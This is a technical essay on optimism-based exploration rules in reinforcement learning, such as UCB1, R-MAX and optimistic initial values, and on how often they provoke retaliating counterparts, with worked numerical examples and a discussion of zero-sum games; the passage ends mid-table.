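# Optimism in the face of uncertainty as an exploration strategy against agents that retaliate

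## How optimistic exploration works, and what changes when someone can answer back

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program, or agent, chooses an action, receives a number that measures how well the choice turned out (the payoff, or reward), and uses past payoffs to choose better next time. For each action it keeps a value estimate, a running guess at what the action is worth. In richer problems the agent also observes a state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as the position on a chessboard. It then keeps a separate estimate for every pair of state and action. Because an action can change the state, its value includes the later payoffs it makes possible as well as the immediate one.

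Such an agent must keep choosing between the action with the best record so far (exploiting) and an action whose record is too short to judge (exploring). The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from a row of slot machines. There is one state, each machine pays out at its own fixed average rate, and the player wants to find the best machine while losing little on the others.

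Optimistic exploration, short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty", resolves the choice by favouring the unknown. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the recipe in general form: gather all the environments that are consistent with the data, find the most favourable one among them, and act as if it were the real one. In practice the agent chooses the action with the highest value that the data still allow. A little-tried action looks good under this rule because few data stand against it. (The "optimistic" gradient methods of game learning are a different idea: they use the last gradient to predict the next one, and have nothing to do with untried actions.)

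### Why a wrong guess is cheap when nature is passive

An optimistic agent tries an action because, given the data so far, the action could still be excellent. If it is, the agent collects a high payoff. If it isn't, the low payoffs correct the agent's estimate, lowering it until another action looks better.

An optimistic agent keeps an interval for each action that contains the action's true average payoff, and it always chooses the action whose interval reaches highest. The best action's true average is therefore no higher than the top of the chosen action's interval, and the chosen action's true average is no lower than the bottom of that interval. So the loss in any one round is at most the interval's width. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) centres its account on this property. Each time the agent tries an action, that action's interval narrows,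 so large losses cannot go on for long. With A actions and T rounds, the total loss grows roughly as sqrt(AT), which is the best any method can do in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

The argument for optimistic exploration requires that a wrong guess lose only a bounded amount of reward and leave the problem unchanged. Slot machines, which don't retaliate, meet both conditions. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proved the best-known guarantee, which requires that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that each machine's expected payoff stay the same whatever the machine has paid before. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) noted that earlier solutions had almost always relied on statistical assumptions about the machines.

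Once there are states, the second condition becomes a requirement that the agent can return to the state it was in. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, give an extreme example where this fails. The agent's first action sends it permanently into one of two regions, one with generally large rewards and the other with generally small ones, and no agent could know in advance which action to take. They measure efficiency from the agent's current state, so an agent stuck in the poor region can still count as near-optimal.

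### Three families of optimistic rule

Upper-confidence rules add a bonus to each action's average payoff and pick the action with the highest sum. The standard one is UCB1, from Auer and colleagues' paper. It tries every action once and from then on scores each action as

average payoff + sqrt(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of times the agent has tried that action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that a score can be high for two reasons, a high average or a short record, and that either makes the action worth choosing.

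The bonus can outweigh many poor rewards. For example, after 100 rounds, an agent might have tried one action 90 times and received 0.6 each time, and another action ten times and received 0.1 each time. The first action scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second scores 0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06, so UCB1 picks the second action again. Because ln t keeps growing, UCB1 keeps returning to every action, though it tries poor ones at longer and longer intervals.

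How strongly the rule favors exploration depends on a constant that differs between authors. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents UCB1 with a bonus of sqrt(3 ln t / 2n), which is somewhat smaller but still picks the poor action in the case above (0.93 against 0.88). Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-TUNED, that scales the bonus by an estimate of how much an action's payoffs vary. On the same record, it gives the poor action about 0.44 and the familiar one about 0.71, so it picks the familiar one. The variant did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a guarantee for it. Because these formulas can lead to different choices on the same record, a reader told that a system "uses UCB" needs to know which formula it uses.

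The second family, exploration bonuses, carries the idea over to problems with states. The usual form, as Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is

beta / sqrt(N(s,a))

where N(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and beta sets the strength. The agent adds this to its reward and plans as usual. A bonus on a distant state then makes the whole path towards it attractive, and the agent may take several unrewarding steps to reach something it has not seen.

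R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the gradual bonus with an all-or-nothing one. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment, in which every untried action gives the largest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where everything gives that reward forever. The agent computes the best plan for this model and follows it. The first time it tries an action, it records the true reward, but the model still shows the action leading to the fictitious state until the agent has tried it a set number of times. The agent then marks the action as known, records where it really leads, and plans again.

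In the analysed version, the number of tries in that waiting period grows with the cube of the number of states, of the planning horizon and of the precision demanded. For two states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula requires more than 500 million tries of each entry. A practical system would have to use a far smaller number, which would determine how often the agent repeats a move that has already turned out badly.

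Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the best plan for the fictitious model either earns close to the best achievable reward in the real world or leads quickly to new information. Their theorem also covers environments that contain an adversary, but only in games where the two players' payoffs add up to a constant. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

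Optimistic initial values need no bonus at all. The designer starts every estimate above any payoff the agent could receive and lets experience bring it down through the ordinary update

Q ← Q + alpha (R − Q)

in which Q is the estimate, R the payoff just received and alpha a step size between 0 and 1. With all estimates starting at 1 and alpha at 0.1, an action that pays 0.6 drops to 0.96. Every untried action still stands at 1, so the agent turns to one of those next, even if it never acts at random. In problems with states the natural starting point is the most that any policy could collect. If payoffs are at most 1 and the agent discounts each further step by a factor gamma, that ceiling is 1 / (1 − gamma), which is where Strehl and Littman's algorithm starts its estimates. For gamma = 0.99 the ceiling is 100.

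This kind of optimism is temporary, because nothing raises the estimates again once experience has lowered them, whereas UCB1's bonus for a neglected action slowly recovers. Brafman and Tennenholtz trace the name to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook, which called the method a "simple trick that can be quite effective on stationary problems". "Stationary" means that the payoffs do not change over time, which may not hold against a rival that retaliates.

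The main alternatives to optimism explore by chance. Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action with the best average but, with a small probability epsilon, picks any action at random. It ignores how much the agent already knows, and *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as injecting undirected noise, which is hopeless when a reward lies at the end of a long and exact sequence of moves. Thompson sampling lies between optimism and epsilon-greedy. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, draws one value from each and takes the action with the highest draw, so it tries uncertain actions often and clearly bad ones rarely.

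On simple problems, optimistic exploration has a smaller advantage over random exploration than its theory might suggest. Auer and colleagues ran seven test cases for 100,000 plays each, including one with two machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. When optimally tuned, a version of epsilon-greedy whose epsilon shrinks over time nearly always performed best, and the optimistic rule UCB1-TUNED came close in most cases. But the best setting for epsilon-greedy varied from case to case, and its performance deteriorated fast with a poor one. Optimistic rules are attractive in practice because they need little tuning, but this advantage carries over to a rival only if the rival's payoffs follow fixed probabilities, as a slot machine's do.

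### Where designers use these bonuses today

The most active current use is in training language models. A model rewarded only for correct final answers to mathematics problems tends to settle on a narrow set of answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) counters this with a bonus of min(1, sqrt(1/N)), where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that question. Counting is feasible because the models studied produce fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples.

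The plain bonus consistently helped the models solve more of the training questions, but it did not consistently help on test questions. The researchers suspect that it leads the model to repeat answers already marked wrong. The checker always gives the same answer the same score, so a single zero is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but the bonus for that answer shrinks only gradually. Their remedy is to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive while an answer has come up fewer than four times and negative once it has come up more than four times. This version did improve test results.

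Other work replaces the exact count with an estimate, since a model seldom produces the same long chain of reasoning twice. Count Counts attaches a fresh set of random coin flips, each plus or minus one, to every visit and trains a network to predict them. The network's best prediction for a given point in the reasoning is the average of the flips it has seen there. The average of N flips has an expected square of 1/N, so a small output signals that the model has visited that point often.

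Optimistic bonuses also appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under the usual penalty for straying from a reference model, an earlier type of bonus yields the same set of policies as no bonus. Under related penalties, it favours answers that the reference model already gives often. Their own bonus corrects for the penalty. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build an upper-confidence bonus from the record of past comparisons. This bonus is large for pairs of answers that differ in ways those comparisons have covered poorly. Both groups report better results than their baselines.

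All these bonuses reward novel answers in training that involves no rival. A checker that marks one answer wrong applies the same standard to the next, and a human annotator who dislikes an answer does not retaliate by making the next question harder. The successes are therefore not evidence that optimism is either safe or dangerous against a counterpart that reacts. Only the way the bonus is calculated carries over. A count-based bonus depends on how rarely the agent has done something, so an untried provocation earns the same bonus as an untried proof.

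### Repeated games and the two-action example

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choices each time they meet. Unlike in a series of separate encounters, a player can remember what the other did earlier and base its next move on that, so it can punish. Here, the counterpart is the other agent, and a provocation is any action by the learning agent that the counterpart may answer by making the learning agent worse off.

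A small example makes the consequences easy to compute. An agent plays 1,000 rounds and in each of them chooses "hold" or "push". The counterpart is either peaceful or hostile. In peace hold pays 0.6 and push pays 0.9; in hostility both pay 0.1. One might think of two firms that share a market, where holding keeps prices steady, pushing undercuts the other firm, and hostility is a price war. Four counterparts differ only in how they respond to a push:

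- The yielding counterpart stays peaceful whatever the agent does.
- The immediate punisher makes each push pay 0.1 in the same round and does nothing more.
- The five-round punisher is hostile for the five rounds after the most recent push, then peaceful again.
- The permanent punisher is hostile for ever after the first push. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger.

The totals over 1,000 rounds follow by simple arithmetic.

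| Counterpart | Hold throughout | Push throughout | Push in round 1, then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 600 | 900 | 600.3 |
| Immediate punisher | 600 | 100 | 599.5 |
| Five-round punisher | 600 | 100.8 | 597.8 |
| Permanent punisher | 600 | 100.8 | 100.8 |

The right-hand column shows how much the agent gains or loses by pushing once. Against the yielding counterpart, a single push earns an extra 0.3 and reveals that much more is available. The agent loses 0.5 against the immediate punisher and 2.2 against the five-round punisher, and it can easily absorb either loss once. Against the permanent punisher it loses 499.2, five-sixths of everything it could have earned by holding. UCB1 starts by trying every action once, so it is committed to nearly all of that loss by round two.

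The yielding counterpart and the immediate punisher behave like slot machines. Each action has a fixed payoff whatever the agent did before, so the case for optimism applies in full. Against the immediate punisher, hold yields 0.6 and push yields 0.1, which is the record used above to illustrate UCB1. With the other two counterparts, the payoff of hold depends on earlier pushes, so Auer and colleagues' condition of a fixed expected payoff fails.

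Retaliation then misdirects the correction that optimism relies on. When the agent pushes once against the five-round punisher, the push is recorded as 0.9. The five bad rounds that follow count against whatever the agent does in them, so if it holds, they count against hold. The permanent punisher distorts the record further. Suppose the agent holds in round one for 0.6, pushes in round two for 0.9, and receives 0.1 for every action after that. After equal numbers of tries, push still has the higher average because its single good payoff was larger. An agent that compares averages would conclude that payoffs are generally low and that push is slightly the better action, and it would never find out that its push caused the low payoffs.

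Giving the agent states solves only part of this problem. If it could see whether the counterpart is peaceful or hostile, it could learn that pushing a peaceful counterpart makes it hostile. But a counterpart's disposition is often hidden, and an agent with no prior knowledge would still have to push to learn the connection. Before the first push, for example, R-MAX models pushing a peaceful counterpart as leading to the highest payoff forever.

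The first push can still be worth making. Suppose the agent knew that it faced either the yielding counterpart or the permanent punisher, and put probability p on the yielding one. Pushing in round one, and continuing unless the counterpart retaliates, earns 900 with probability p and 100.8 otherwise. Holding throughout earns a certain 600, so pushing has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds about 0.62. A cautious agent might require a higher p. A longer game with the same payoffs would leave the threshold almost unchanged, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow together. An agent following an optimistic rule doesn't use p. It acts as if it faces the yielding counterpart as long as the data leave that possible, which they always do before the first push.

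## Counting how often each rule will try a provocative action

Every optimistic rule described so far tries the provocative action at least once, because an untried action has no bad results on record. How many more times the rule tries it depends on the rule's formula, a few settings and how the counterpart responds. In a small problem, a designer can calculate the number before running anything.

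The designer first assumes a particular counterpart and writes down the reward for each action against it, then writes the rule's score for push as a function of the number of pushes so far. That score falls as pushes accumulate, and the count at which it drops below the score for hold is the predicted number of provocations. This method works only if an action's reward doesn't depend on earlier actions. When retaliation arrives late, earlier pushes change the averages used in the scores, so the designer has to work through the rounds one at a time, by hand or with a short program.

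### A counterpart that punishes at once

Against the immediate punisher, hold always pays 0.6 and push always pays 0.1. After n pushes and m holds, UCB1 pushes again in round t if

0.1 + sqrt(2 ln t / n) > 0.6 + sqrt(2 ln t / m)

Near the end of the 1,000 rounds, 2 ln t is about 13.8. The agent has held about 960 times by then, so the bonus for hold is 0.12, and UCB1 chooses push only if the bonus for push is above 0.62. This is true while n is below 36, so UCB1 pushes 36 times and earns 582 instead of 600. Fourteen of the pushes fall in the first 100 rounds, and a game ten times as long would contain only 63 pushes.

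Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, give the general formula. For an action whose average payoff lies below the best one by some gap, the number of tries in T rounds is close to

(1 / sqrt(m) + gap / sqrt(2 ln T))^(−2)

where m is the number of tries of the best action. With a gap of 0.5 and m = 964, this gives 36.0. They proved that, even when payoffs are random, the ratio of the actual count to this number tends to 1 as the game gets longer. Their version of the rule uses ln T from the start instead of ln t, which moves a few pushes forward (17 in the first 100 rounds) and leaves the total at 36.

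Although Thompson sampling randomizes its choices, Han (2026) found in *Thompson sampling* that the number of times it tries a worse action also settles on a predictable value. But when actions tie for best, the split between them stays random however long the game lasts.

The figure most readers will find in a textbook is much larger. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 tries a worse action, on average, no more than

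8 ln T / gap² + 1 + π²/3

times, which comes to about 225 in the example. This is a bound, which means that the average stays below it for every set of machines with payoffs between 0 and 1 and that gap. A prediction estimates what will happen in one particular case. Anyone who reads the bound as a forecast will expect six times too many pushes.

The proof shows where the slack comes from. UCB1 can choose push late in the game only if hold's average is below its true mean by more than hold's bonus, push's average is above its true mean by more than push's bonus, or push's bonus is still more than half the gap. The first two events are rare and, with rounding, add at most 1 + π²/3 tries. The third is impossible after push has been tried 8 ln T / gap² times, or 221. The example involves no luck, so push's bonus must be at least as large as the whole gap. Doubling the required bonus divides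 the number of tries by four, which leaves 55. Push's bonus must also make up for hold's bonus, which lowers the number to 36.

The figure of 55 matches a classical formula for how an ideal rule behaves in very long games. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, showed that the formula is exact for UCB1 only when the gap is much larger than a threshold that shrinks as the game lengthens. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and noise of standard deviation 1, that threshold is on the order of 0.12. The example's gap is four times as large, yet the formula still overestimates by half.

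A designer who wants fewer provocations can shrink the bonus. Halving it cuts the count from 36 to 12. But Han and colleagues found that when payoffs are noisy, a bonus below a certain multiple of the noise makes the average count unreliable, because the distribution of counts has a heavy tail, with few tries of the worse action in most runs but a great many in a small number of them. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so halving UCB1's bonus brings it about as low as it can go without crossing that threshold.

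### The settings behind optimistic initial values

With optimistic initial values the count follows from the update rule. Each time the agent receives a payoff r, the distance between its estimate and r shrinks by the factor 1 − alpha:

Q_n − r = (1 − alpha)(Q_(n−1) − r)

Applying this n times gives

Q_n = r + (Q_0 − r)(1 − alpha)^n

Against the immediate punisher, r is 0.1 for push. The estimate for hold falls towards 0.6 but never below it, so the agent stops pushing permanently once the estimate for push is under 0.6. With alpha = 0.1 and Q_0 = 1, the estimate for push is 0.631 after five pushes and 0.578 after six, so the agent pushes at most six times. The sixth push comes in round 31, after 25 holds have lowered the estimate for hold to 0.629. With Q_0 = 10, the agent pushes 29 times, the last in round 89.

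The designer sets Q_0 and alpha, while the counterpart controls r and, together with the game, determines the payoff from hold. A starting value ten times too high multiplies the provocations by almost five here, so a loose guess at the largest possible payoff does harm that it would not do against a slot machine. The step size, alpha, matters about as much. With Q_0 at 1, an alpha of 0.5 allows one push and an alpha of 0.01 allows 59.

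Some implementations use a step size of 1/n, which makes the estimate the plain average of the payoffs. The first payoff then replaces the starting value entirely. *Multi-armed bandit* (dloranc, 2017) notes that the initial value has no influence once the agent has tried each action. Such an agent pushes the immediate punisher exactly once, whatever Q_0 is. A constant alpha instead gives recent payoffs more weight than old ones, which helps when payoffs drift (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction*). A designer who chooses it for that reason also makes the initial optimism last longer.

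R-MAX has the most direct setting, K, which is the number of tries after which it marks an action as known. Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, called the theoretical values of K impractical and tested values from 50 to 300. They found that the length of the low-reward learning period grew in proportion to K, and that K can be 1 if the designer knows in advance that the environment is deterministic.

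| Rule and setting | Pushes in 1,000 rounds against the immediate punisher | After that |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 36 | continues, ever more rarely |
| UCB1 with bonus sqrt(3 ln t / 2n) | 29 | continues, ever more rarely |
| UCB1-TUNED | 7 | continues, ever more rarely |
| Optimistic initial values, Q_0 = 1, alpha = 0.1 | 6 | none after round 31 |
| Optimistic initial values, Q_0 = 10, alpha = 0.1 | 29 | none after round 89 |
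| R-MAX | K | none after round 2K |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon = 0.1 | about 50 | continues at one round in 20 |

Epsilon-greedy, the rule without optimism, provokes this counterpart most often unless K is large. It explores in a tenth of all rounds and picks push in half of those, however badly push has turned out before. In 10,000 rounds it would push about 500 times, compared with 63 for UCB1. So when a provocation takes one step and the retaliation is immediate and limited, optimistic exploration provokes less often.

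### A forgiving counterpart that never gets the chance to forgive

An agent that pushes once against the five-round punisher, which makes peace again after five quiet rounds, loses only 2.2 if it holds from then on. But UCB1 loses nearly everything, and the first seven rounds show why. Suppose the agent has no memory of the counterpart's mood and tries hold first.

| Round | Score of hold | Score of push | Choice | Payoff | Average of hold afterwards | Average of push afterwards |
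|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | hold | 0.6 | 0.60 | – |
| 2 | – | – | push | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.08 | push | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.55 | hold | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.68 | push | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 1.40 | hold | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 1.36 | 1.46 | push | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The agent records 0.9 for its first push, and the retaliation begins in round 3. In rounds 4 and 6, the agent attributes the loss from retaliation to hold. After seven rounds, push has a higher average than hold, 0.30 to 0.27.

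From then on the two actions look almost identical, and the bonus makes the agent choose whichever it has tried less. It alternates, with an occasional extra push because push's average stays slightly higher. It never holds five times in a row, so the counterpart stays hostile to the end. UCB1 pushes 502 times in 1,000 rounds and collects 101.3. Its record is the same, round for round, as it would be against the permanent punisher, so the agent cannot learn from it that five holds in a row would end the hostility.

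The prediction of 36 pushes depended on a gap of 0.5 between the two actions. Retaliation that affects both actions removes this gap, which was the only thing limiting how often the rule pushed. Khamaru and Zhang's theorem implies that the upper-confidence rule tries nearly equal actions equally often in the long run, and that happens here. However, the theorem assumes fixed averages, so it doesn't strictly cover this counterpart.

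Optimistic initial values cause the same problem as the bonus. With Q_0 = 1 and alpha = 0.1, the estimates for hold and push fall together towards 0.1, and the agent alternates between the two actions for as long as it can tell the estimates apart. The limit of six pushes no longer applies, because hold no longer yields 0.6. An agent with no optimism, which tries each action once and then always takes the one with the better average, does even worse. It pushes about 615 times, because push's one good payoff was larger than hold's and takes longer to average out. All three agents attribute a delayed punishment to the wrong action. An agent that played each action in long blocks would at least see peace return.

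### What changes when the agent can see the hostility

Adding a label for peace or hostility to the agent's state does not fix the problem by itself. Suppose the agent keeps separate averages for peace and hostility but still compares only immediate payoffs. In peace, push has the higher payoff (0.9 against 0.6), and in hostility both actions have a payoff of 0.1. The agent therefore pushes in peace and alternates between the two actions in hostility, so the hostility never ends.

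The agent must also include later payoffs in the value of an action. A single push against the five-round punisher gains 0.3 immediately and loses 0.5 in each of the next five rounds. An agent that discounts each further round by a factor gamma prefers holding if gamma is above about 0.38, as it is in nearly all practical settings.

The state must also distinguish a counterpart with five rounds of anger left from one with a single round left. If both are labelled "hostile", an agent that holds once in that state, sees more hostility and marks the entry as known will conclude that holding does not help. Adding a countdown of the remaining hostile rounds solves this and gives six states with two actions each. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent always recognises which state it has reached and sees what its adversary did. This assumption is hard to meet with a real counterpart, because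 the agent cannot observe the countdown directly.

R-MAX does well when it is given the countdown, a long planning horizon and a K of 1. It tries push once in each of the six states, finds that every push resets the countdown to five, and holds from round 23 onwards. It collects 590 of the possible 600.

If R-MAX happens to try hold before push in each hostile state, the counterpart makes peace while some hostile pushes are still untried. The agent then pushes the peaceful counterpart a second time, even though it already knows exactly how the counterpart will answer, to get back into hostility and try the remaining moves. The total is then seven pushes and a payoff of 588, so the detour loses little payoff. The loss would be larger with K = 50, because the agent would need 300 pushes, 50 of each of the six kinds, and could reach most of them only by first waiting out part of the hostility.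 Exploration would take about 1,100 rounds, more than the game has.

### Escalation in several steps

Many conflicts escalate gradually, and the worst response comes only after a series of provocations. Suppose a counterpart tolerates four pushes in a row but retaliates after the fifth, and any hold returns both sides to the start. Suppose also that the agent's record leads it to prefer holding at every stage.

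Epsilon-greedy will almost never observe what happens at the fifth push. With epsilon = 0.1 and two actions, it makes a given exploratory move with probability 0.05 in each round. The probability of five in a row is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 3 in 10,000.

R-MAX, with K = 1 and a state that records the number of successive pushes, makes five pushes in a row within 20 rounds. There are five stages, with two moves at each. To try hold at every stage, the agent has to push its way to each one and then hold, which returns it to the first stage. This takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 rounds, and the five pushes in a row take five more. If the agent breaks ties between untried moves by choosing push, it needs five rounds in total.

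The difference lies in planning. R-MAX computes the best route to its fictitious state of maximal reward, so the agent accepts low rewards on the pushes along the way. A planner with the count-based bonus beta / sqrt(N(s,a)) does the same as long as the bonus at the end outweighs the losses along the way. *The many faces of optimism (2008)* describes a method that has a similar imagined state, the "garden of Eden", and splits each action's value into a part for reward and a part for exploration. An auditor can use this split to see how much of a provocation's estimated value comes from evidence and how much from optimism.

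Designers have good reasons to want this behaviour. In one of Bab and Brafman's tests, two agents had to cross a small grid to a shared goal. R-MAX learned the shortest route in all 100 trials, while an uncoordinated version of epsilon-greedy learning did so in 62. Agents that explore at random are also unlikely to try an unusual combination of moves, because they must all deviate in the same round. If each of n agents independently deviates with probability 1/t in round t, they all deviate together with probability 1/t^n. Random explorers are therefore unlikely to reach either a distant reward or a distant conflict that depends on such a combination.

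Punishment can make a planner of this kind more willing to explore. Bab and Brafman observe that R-MAX remains strongly biased towards exploring as long as its actual return is below the best it could achieve. Suppose an agent plans 20 rounds ahead and can take a detour that pays nothing until it reaches an untried move, which might then pay 0.9 a round. When the known alternative pays 0.6 a round, the detour is worth taking only if it lasts no more than six rounds. If hostility has cut the alternative to 0.1 and the agent sees no way to restore it, the agent will accept a detour of up to 17 rounds. Punishment meant to discourage experiments may therefore prompt more of them, unless the agent can see that the experiment caused the punishment and that the punishment ends when the experiment does.

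Random exploration keeps producing single-step provocations but rarely climbs an escalation ladder. Directed exploration soon stops repeating a provocation whose penalty the agent can observe, but it drives the agent to find out what is at the top of the ladder. Which is worse depends on which step triggers the counterpart's serious response. If the first provocation is enough, both kinds of agent will trigger it, since epsilon-greedy with these settings makes its first random provocation after 20 rounds on average.

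### Why untested threats do not deter an optimistic learner

A successful deterrent threat is never carried out, so an agent that learns only from payoffs cannot tell whether the threat is credible. While the agent holds, it receives 0.6 every round against both the yielding counterpart and the permanent punisher, so even a thousand rounds of holding provide no evidence about which one it faces. An optimistic rule assumes the best case when it lacks evidence, and therefore treats credible and empty threats alike.

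Loftin and colleagues describe a game in which the optimistic algorithm again fails to account for an opponent's veto. One player chooses among several tasks, and for all but one of them the opponent can end the game in a tie before the task begins. Until the learner has solved a task, the algorithm assumes that both players could win by completing it, and so that the opponent will let the learner proceed. The learner may train for long periods on tasks that no sensible opponent would let it attempt.

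This may ask too much of an algorithm without prior knowledge, which, as Brafman and Tennenholtz point out, cannot conclude that an action is good unless it tries the others and compares. But few real agents need to start with no prior knowledge. A designer can give the agent a prior belief. A model of the counterpart can predict retaliation that has not happened yet. An agent pretrained on accounts of price wars or feuds may already associate the first provocation with what tends to follow.

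In the two-action example, the designer can easily supply the missing belief. If the initial estimates are 0.5 for push and 1 for hold, a greedy agent never pushes, because its estimate for hold never falls below 0.6. The designer can do the same for UCB1 by adding imaginary observations to its record. With 37 imaginary pushes, each with a reward of 0.1, UCB1 makes no real push in 1,000 rounds.

But the bonus keeps growing with ln t, so a fixed amount of imaginary evidence only delays the first real push under UCB1. In a longer game against a counterpart that stays peaceful, that push would come at about round 1,070.

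A different weakness of pretraining is that the exploration rule may never use what the agent learned from it. A count-based bonus depends only on past tries, so the agent can correctly predict retaliation and still receive the full bonus for provoking it. The prediction restrains the agent only if the designer includes it in the quantity that the rule maximises, for example by counting predicted outcomes as tries or by capping the bonus where the model predicts retaliation.

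A pessimistic belief also reduces an agent's reward, and the agent will never discover this by holding. If it never pushes against the yielding counterpart, it forgoes 300 over the 1,000 rounds, and its record is identical to that of an agent whose caution saved it from the permanent punisher.

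## Checking whether the counterpart is a pure opponent

Whether a provocation can bring new losses depends first on what the counterpart stands to gain. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. The payoffs can also add up to a constant other than zero without changing how anyone should play. An opponent that plays such a game well is already doing the agent as much harm as it can, because that is how it increases its own payoff, so a provocation gives it no new way to punish. When both sides lose from conflict, a peaceful counterpart could do more harm than it does, and a provocation can lead it to do so.

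In the two-action example, the agent earns 0.6 a round by holding while the counterpart is peaceful, but a hostile counterpart limits it to 0.1. The agent risks losing that 0.5 difference when it pushes, and the difference exists only because the counterpart prefers peace. A competent pure opponent would have been hostile from the start, so the agent would never have seen a payoff of 0.6.

### Telling the two cases apart

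If both sides' payoffs are on a common scale, the designer can add them up for each outcome. If each of two firms earns 0.6 in peace and 0.1 in a price war, the totals are 1.2 and 0.2, so the game is not zero-sum. Often there is no common scale, and then it is better to look for two outcomes that both sides rank in the same order. One such pair shows that the counterpart is not a pure opponent.

Whether the counterpart is a pure opponent can depend on the payoff the designer chooses. Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so two firms that care only about share are playing a zero-sum game. A price war, however, can lower both firms' profits. An agent rewarded for market share would therefore treat its rival as a pure opponent, and its reward would not reflect the profits its owner lost in a price war.

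O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Stochastic matrix games with bandit feedback*, give several plausible cases of pure opposition, such as an attacker trying to enter a computer system and a defender trying to keep the attacker out. They also say that war can be modelled as a zero-sum game, which is true of a contest over a fixed piece of territory but not of a war that destroys what both sides were fighting over, because that leaves both worse off.

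The counterpart's past behaviour is also evidence. If it could have hurt the agent more than it did, either it plays badly or it has something of its own to lose. The agent can draw this inference only if it knows what the counterpart could have done, and it cannot learn that just by holding.

### What a pure opponent cannot take away

The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that von Neumann proved in 1928 that the opponent can also keep the player from averaging more than this. To guarantee this value, a player usually needs a mixed strategy, which chooses moves at random with set probabilities. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

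In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time, which earns 0.5 a round on average. Suppose an opponent plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each. An agent that always plays rock earns an average of 0.7 a round. If the opponent notices and switches to paper, the agent earns nothing until it reacts, but it can switch to random play at any time and average 0.5 from then on. The opponent cannot push that average any lower, however long it remembers the agent's earlier moves.

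This holds because each round restarts the same game. In a zero-sum game with states, a bad move can do lasting damage, as losing a queen does in chess. But the damage comes from the resulting position, which the opponent would exploit even without provocation.

### Optimism when the payoffs are unknown

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs cannot compute the equilibrium and has to learn it while playing. O'Donoghue and colleagues studied this problem for matrix games, in which both sides move at the same time and a table gives the payoff for every pair of moves. After each round, the learner sees the opponent's move and a noisy version of the resulting payoff.

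Their upper-confidence rule keeps a separate average and a separate bonus for each pair of moves. In each round, it adds the bonuses to the averages, treats the resulting optimistic table as the real game and plays the equilibrium strategy of that game. With k moves for the learner, m for the opponent, T rounds and average payoffs between 0 and 1, the learner's total falls short of T times the value by no more than

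1 + 2 sqrt(mkT ln(2mkT²))

on average. This is true of every opponent, including one that knows the table and the learner's probabilities in each round.

The proof extends the argument for slot machines to games. With high probability, the optimistic table overstates every payoff, so its value is at least the true value. The learner's strategy guarantees that value in the optimistic table against any move. So if the learner earns less than the true value in some round, the shortfall is at most the bonus on the pair of moves the two sides played, and that bonus then shrinks. The opponent can therefore exploit the learner's optimism only by revealing the payoffs the learner overestimated.

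The bound is weak for short games. With two moves on each side and 1,000 rounds, it is about 505, more than half the total at stake. With 100,000 rounds, it is about 6,340, or 0.06 per round.

Thompson sampling, which draws a payoff table at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays that table's equilibrium, has no such guarantee. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this with a small game in which the learner knows every payoff except r, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

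| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | r | 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0 | −1 |

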